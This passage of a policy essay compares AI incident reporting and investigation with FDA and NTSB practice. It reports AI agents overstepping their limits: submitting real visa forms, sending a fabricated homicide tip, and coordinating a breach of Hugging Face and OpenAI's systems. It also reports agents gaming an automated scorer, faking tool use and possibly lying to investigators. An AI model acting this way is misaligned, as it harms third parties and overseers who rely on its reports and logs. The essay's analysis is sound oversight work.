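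In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports from the FDA's data on medical devices that use machine learning. Problems with the data fed into the device contributed to 82 per cent of the reported events. Mistakes in using the devices accounted for only 7 per cent but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

A flaw may not show in any single case, as with Rite Aid's face recognition. For example, a scanner's software might miss slightly more tumours in one group of patients. In 2025, Babic and colleagues reviewed reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's system was insufficient for judging their safety, partly because it did not properly capture how a model's performance declined as its patients or data changed.

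### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim's study of nine American industries, including nuclear power, rail and pesticides, helps explain why one system can't easily do the jobs of both NASA's and the FDA's. A system for learning from small failures needs candid accounts, so it usually promises confidentiality and freedom from punishment, while a system for holding somebody responsible needs names and a regulator with the power to act. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursued both goals, because people are reluctant to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. They suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two goals.

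CSET wants its reports to serve both purposes, and the external body it proposes could be a regulator or a professional association. Which one it is would affect what people are willing to report. It would be more workable for companies to report serious harm to a regulator and for staff to be able to send near misses to a body without enforcement powers. This would require CSET to move some near misses out of the mandatory system. Wei and Heim note that near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and that researchers agree it should not lead to punishment.

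Having separate recipients can also make reporting more burdensome. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies, some of them duplicates. One way around this problem is the approach of the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report and forwards it to the agencies concerned.

### Safe harbours and the case against them

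A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions. Gailmard and colleagues suggest shielding companies from punitive enforcement when they report promptly and openly, unless they have been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* goes further and proposes protection from legal liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends only a pilot of safe harbours.

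There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from disclosure in lawsuits. But the physicians were predicting their own behaviour as individuals, and a company with a legal department may respond differently.

Immunity could also weaken a company's reasons to prevent harm. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1 per cent on average, possibly by deterring careless security. If a safe harbour is too broad, a developer could report a fault it had known about for months and escape penalties for the harm it caused. Close cooperation with industry can lead a regulator to serve the interests of the companies it oversees.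 Manufacturers already use protective orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public, so further secrecy would have drawbacks.

Without any protection, however, companies that fear lawsuits may keep fewer records. The aviation system avoids the worst of both problems by limiting what it protects. A similar system for AI could protect reports of inadvertent near misses and leave companies fully liable for actual harm. A legislature could also bar lawyers from using the report itself as evidence but let victims prove their case by other means.

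### Who has the evidence

Evidence about an AI incident is often split among several organisations. For example, a clinic's note-taking app might invent an allergy, causing a patient to receive the wrong drug. The clinic knows what happened to the patient, and the app's maker may have the recording and the instructions it gave the model. The model's developer knows how it trained the model and may have seen similar errors elsewhere, but it may never hear about this patient. If only the developer had to report, the regulator might not learn of the incident. A report from the clinic alone would probably not include the cause.

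Reporting could follow the FDA's chain of duties. The clinic would tell the regulator and the app's maker, and the maker would add its records and notify the model's developer. Each would report what it knew under a shared incident number, and the regulator would not have to wait for them to agree on the cause.

Members of the public are more likely to complain to a company than to a government. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had problems with products, in which 81 per cent told the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent the manufacturer and only 10 per cent a government agency. CSET's 2024 report excludes complaints to companies from its definition of incident reporting. Unless the law required companies to pass on serious complaints, the public channel would miss many of them.

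Even the victim of an incident involving an AI agent may not know whom to contact. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed its breach before OpenAI came forward. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. It also wants the duty to report to cover incidents during training, testing and internal use, when the developer may be the only party with records.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case for mandatory reporting. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers of these models struggle to observe incidents, and recommend reporting across the whole supply chain. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model used in such an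 attack might not know about it, and the attacker would not want to report it. A regulator would depend on reports from victims, security researchers and hosting companies, which is a good reason to keep CSET's voluntary and citizen channels.

### Duties and deadlines in the AI laws

California, New York and the EU all place the main duty on the company that develops or supplies the AI.

| Law | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline |
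|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | State oversight office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Providers | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
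| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

In California, the 24-hour notice goes to an authority that can respond, such as the police. The state also accepts reports from the public. It can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to report, but only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some actors reasons to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

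The EU's rules come closest to the FDA's chain of duties. An organisation using a high-risk system must tell the provider about a serious incident and then notify the authorities. Providers may send an incomplete first report and add to it later, so they can meet a short deadline before they know the cause.

The AI laws allow more secrecy than the crash-reporting order does. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law and will publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. EU authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. These rules may make companies more candid, but they prevent outside researchers from studying individual reports, which researchers can do with the FDA's data.

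The deadlines depend on a company knowing about the incident. OpenAI overlooked its agents' activity for about two months, so even a one-hour deadline would not have sped up a report on them.

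## What a report would contain and who would investigate

Dixon and Frase propose a form with nine components. Regulators could choose how companies answer, for example with multiple-choice lists, rating scales or free text.

| Component | What a company would report | Transport or health precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident or near miss | Yes, especially for near misses |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic, reputational, public interest, human rights, psychological | Partly; the categories are the OECD's |
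| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as poor training data; other factors, such as misuse or weak governance | Yes, through root cause analysis |
| Severity factors | Remediability, level of severity, distribution of harm, exposed population, duration, optionality, frequency | Yes for grading severity, but not for this set of factors |
| Technical information | System card, model card, datasheet | Yes for technical data, but not for these documents |
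| Context and circumstances | Purpose, sector, dates, location, reporter, existing safeguards and policies | Yes, especially for safeguards |
| Entities and individuals | Provider, operator and deployer; who suffered harm, and whether they were users | Yes |
| Incident response | Action after the event, such as shutting the system down | Partly; severity grades guide the response |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using UNESCO's tool or the OECD's AI principles | No |

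The severity factors include remediability, which is how far victims can return to a position at least as good as before, and optionality, which is whether people could challenge, correct or opt out of the system's output.

### Filling in the form for the visa applications

In May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications to a live US State Department website during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

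Most of the other details come from press reports. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that a State Department spokesman confirmed the visa applications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that the government had processed none of them when they were discovered. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents sent them after their practice environments failed to load.

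Much of the form is easy to fill in. Anthropic was the provider, operator and deployer, and would also be the reporter. The State Department was an affected non-user, and the dates are May and August. The failed practice environments would go under technical factors, and the agents' access to the live web would go under missing safeguards. In response, Anthropic notified the agencies concerned and briefed the White House. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut live web access for internal evaluations.

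The type of event is harder to determine. Anthropic says that the cases in its account had "minimal real-world impact". Officials may have spent time finding and discarding the applications, but that barely fits any of the four kinds of harm in CSET's definition. A regulator would have to name the harm that almost followed to call the event a near miss, and officials might never have acted on an incomplete application. The remaining possibility is a hazard, which CSET would leave to voluntary reporting, so its rules might not have required a report at all. Yet Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to order companies to report such events.

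Anthropic's tests also sent a fabricated homicide report to the authorities in Philadelphia. That is easier to classify as at least a near miss, because police could have questioned an innocent person.

The form has no field for some important facts, including when the company discovered the incident. Without that date, a regulator could not tell whether Anthropic knew about the May application before August, and so could have prevented the other 19, or whether its monitoring had missed a submission to a government website for about three months. Dixon and Frase cite advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology to track response times, which also cannot be calculated without the discovery date.

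The form also has no field for the agent's instructions, or for whether it knew that the website was real. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each of its 44 incidents on overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task, and on deception. Twenty-five involved elements of both. Those scores would help distinguish an agent that mistook the State Department's website for a practice copy from one that knew it was real and carried on.

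### Model documents and action logs

The technical part of the form relies on three standard documents. A system card covers a whole system's data, models and code, while a model card gives a model's intended use and its training and evaluation data. A datasheet explains why and how a dataset was compiled. These documents can help investigators find some causes. For example, if a hospital used a diagnostic model on children but the model card specified adults, that mismatch would be an obvious possible cause to investigate.

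But all three describe a system in general, and an incident would not change their contents. To explain the visa applications, an investigator would need the exact model version, its instructions, the tools it had permission to use and a log of its actions. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to preserve records of users' interactions, agents' actions and changes to tasks or permissions, as well as organisational records, such as who approved a change to the system's design.

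A search that Anthropic made after separate cybersecurity incidents shows that logs can support conclusions nobody could reach or check from a model card. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet during tests, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

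Outsiders can't count on getting such records. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of U.S. Rep. Casar complained that the company had not released the logs he had requested. The letter also said that Anthropic had not fully answered questions on subjects including the models' task prompts and reasoning traces (the written steps a model produces while working).

The flight-recorder idea in Dixon and Frase's 2024 report could partly solve this problem. An AI recorder could keep the model version, prompts, tool use and outputs in a fixed format, so a company would not have to reconstruct them later.

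Such a recorder would intrude on privacy far more than an aircraft's does, because a cockpit recorder captures a crew at work, while a chatbot's logs may contain a user's medical history or marital problems. Sidhu and colleagues raise this concern and cite research on attacks that re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. The recorder could also expose trade secrets, since reasoning traces may help a competitor understand how a developer trained its model. When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

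AI agents can also tamper with their own records, which an aircraft cannot do. METR estimates that agents faked some tool use in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though every case it found was a small test. A recorder would therefore have to run where the agent could not reach it. A regulator could limit the loss of privacy and secrecy by having companies store the logs themselves and hand over only the part surrounding a serious incident.

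CSET's 2025 form specifies what companies should disclose but not which records they should keep, so a company could truthfully answer that it has no logs. Sidhu and colleagues address this by publishing their 2026 reporting template together with monitoring guidelines. They also describe an older classification scheme, one of CSET's sources, in which analysts mark each label as "known" or "potential". CSET's form has no such marker, even though Dixon and Frase expect companies to file before all the facts are clear.

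### Why CSET offers no severity scale

Dixon and Frase collect severity factors because regulators need them to set priorities. They do not propose a severity scale because the severity of a harm depends heavily on context, except in clear extremes such as death. People, organisations and governments may judge the same harm differently.

Hospitals have an easier task because they grade what happened to one patient. Their scales typically run from no harm, through temporary and permanent harm, to death, and a clinician can often choose the level from the medical record. The cybersecurity score, which runs from 0 to 10, rates the flaw itself, so a flaw can score 9.8 before anyone has exploited it. An analyst answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely and whether it would expose data, and a published formula converts the answers into a number.

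An AI scale would probably need both kinds of measurement. The visa applications would rank near the bottom for harm done, but an agent that readily submits official forms on live websites could cause serious trouble elsewhere. Rite Aid's face recognition would be hard to place on either existing scale, because part of the harm was that it fell disproportionately on women and certain ethnic groups. CSET's factor for the distribution of harm covers this.

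Combining seven factors into one number would require weighting them, and there is no agreed way to compare a thousand false accusations of shoplifting with one broken leg. One of the factors is "level of severity", so somebody would still have to make the judgement that a scale is supposed to standardise.

CSET's investigation agency would examine "significant" incidents, but it would need a scale or another threshold to decide which ones qualify. A short list of triggers, such as a death or an AI agent's intrusion into another organisation's systems, would be enough to start with.

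### How the NTSB investigates

After a major air crash, the NTSB sends a team to the site. Its investigators have legal authority to inspect wreckage and records, and the board can issue subpoenas. Specialists at its laboratory read the flight recorders.

The companies involved usually take part in an NTSB crash investigation. The NTSB can invite the airline, the manufacturers and the unions to join as parties because they know the equipment and procedures, and the FAA participates by right. The parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but they cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them. NTSB staff write the analysis without the parties. The board's members then vote on a probable cause, often a year or more after the crash, and the NTSB publishes its report and much of the evidence.

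The board cannot enforce its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days to any it receives, but it can decline to act. Federal law also bars the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear what the board concludes.

Hospital investigations are less independent. Under the Joint Commission's policy, a hospital normally analyses its own sentinel events, although the Commission may review the analysis.

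### What METR could and could not examine

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach is a useful test of how much an outside body can find out without legal powers. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They took no payment, though OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

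OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts with unedited reasoning and a copy of the agents' message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They had only about 285 transcripts at first, but OpenAI invited them back and gave them more after they pointed out gaps.

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Earlier coverage, including an article by The Decoder, had described the aim as stealing test solutions.

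The investigators also identified conditions that contributed to the breach. Some of the hacking tasks were impossible, so agents looked for ways to cheat and found the message board. Many agents went to great lengths because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check.

These findings do not fully explain the cause. OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The investigation also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards and its plans to prevent a recurrence. It did not cover attacks on other targets either, although OpenAI had said the breach compromised credentials on four more platforms,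 according to The Decoder.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms. It used this power to withhold some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. METR could not run that model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

The investigators had so much data that they had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. This was like crash investigators having to rely on an instrument from the aircraft they were investigating. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had lied.

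### The case for a standing agency

METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. METR says this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An agency with legal powers could largely avoid this conflict because it would not need an invitation to investigate, just as the NTSB does not need one from an airline.

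An agency could also examine events that no single company can see in full. Dixon and Frase want it to study how much users trusted and relied on a system, why existing safeguards failed, and how many people an incident exposed to harm. Investigators could then assess whether similar cases had gone unreported. In the note-taking app example, an agency could obtain records from the clinic, the app's maker and the model's developer.

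Independent experts would be hard to find, because the people who best understand a frontier model mostly work for its developer. The NTSB handles a similar problem by bringing companies into its investigations. In aviation, however, an airline and an engine maker often have opposing interests and can challenge each other's accounts. When an internal AI test goes wrong, the developer may be the only party that understands the system.

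Secrecy is easier to manage, because an agency could read confidential training records without publishing them, much as the NTSB withholds cockpit audio but can release a transcript of the relevant parts. The agency would need strong security, since a collection of several developers' secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an AI incident. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and the Hugging Face agents were reacting to messages from hundreds of others. But if a developer preserves the model and its test environment, investigators can run variations of the incident thousands of times, which they can't do with a plane crash. An agency would therefore need the power to make companies preserve both and give investigators secure access.

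The NTSB's recommendations carry weight partly because regulators such as the FAA can make them binding. American regulators of cars and medical devices could do the same for AI in their fields, but no federal regulator has comparable authority over general-purpose models. An investigative agency's recommendations on those models would depend on companies' goodwill, public pressure or new legislation to take effect.

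### Federal steps since October 2026

The federal government has begun to demand disclosure but has not created an investigator like the NTSB. President Trump established a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to Cross. After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force told AI companies to reveal unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and cooperate with law enforcement, and called the requirement "not optional". It has since begun work with a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

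This trigger suits the visa applications better than CSET's definition does, because a company doesn't have to decide whether harm occurred or nearly occurred. But AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) notes that the administration had not specified an enforcement process or penalties when it announced the requirement.

The task force has also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That might encourage candour, but the demand to cooperate with law enforcement could discourage it. The NTSB investigates to find causes and leaves prosecution to others. A company may worry that a prosecutor will see what it tells the task force, and limits on regulatory liability would not necessarily protect it from criminal charges.
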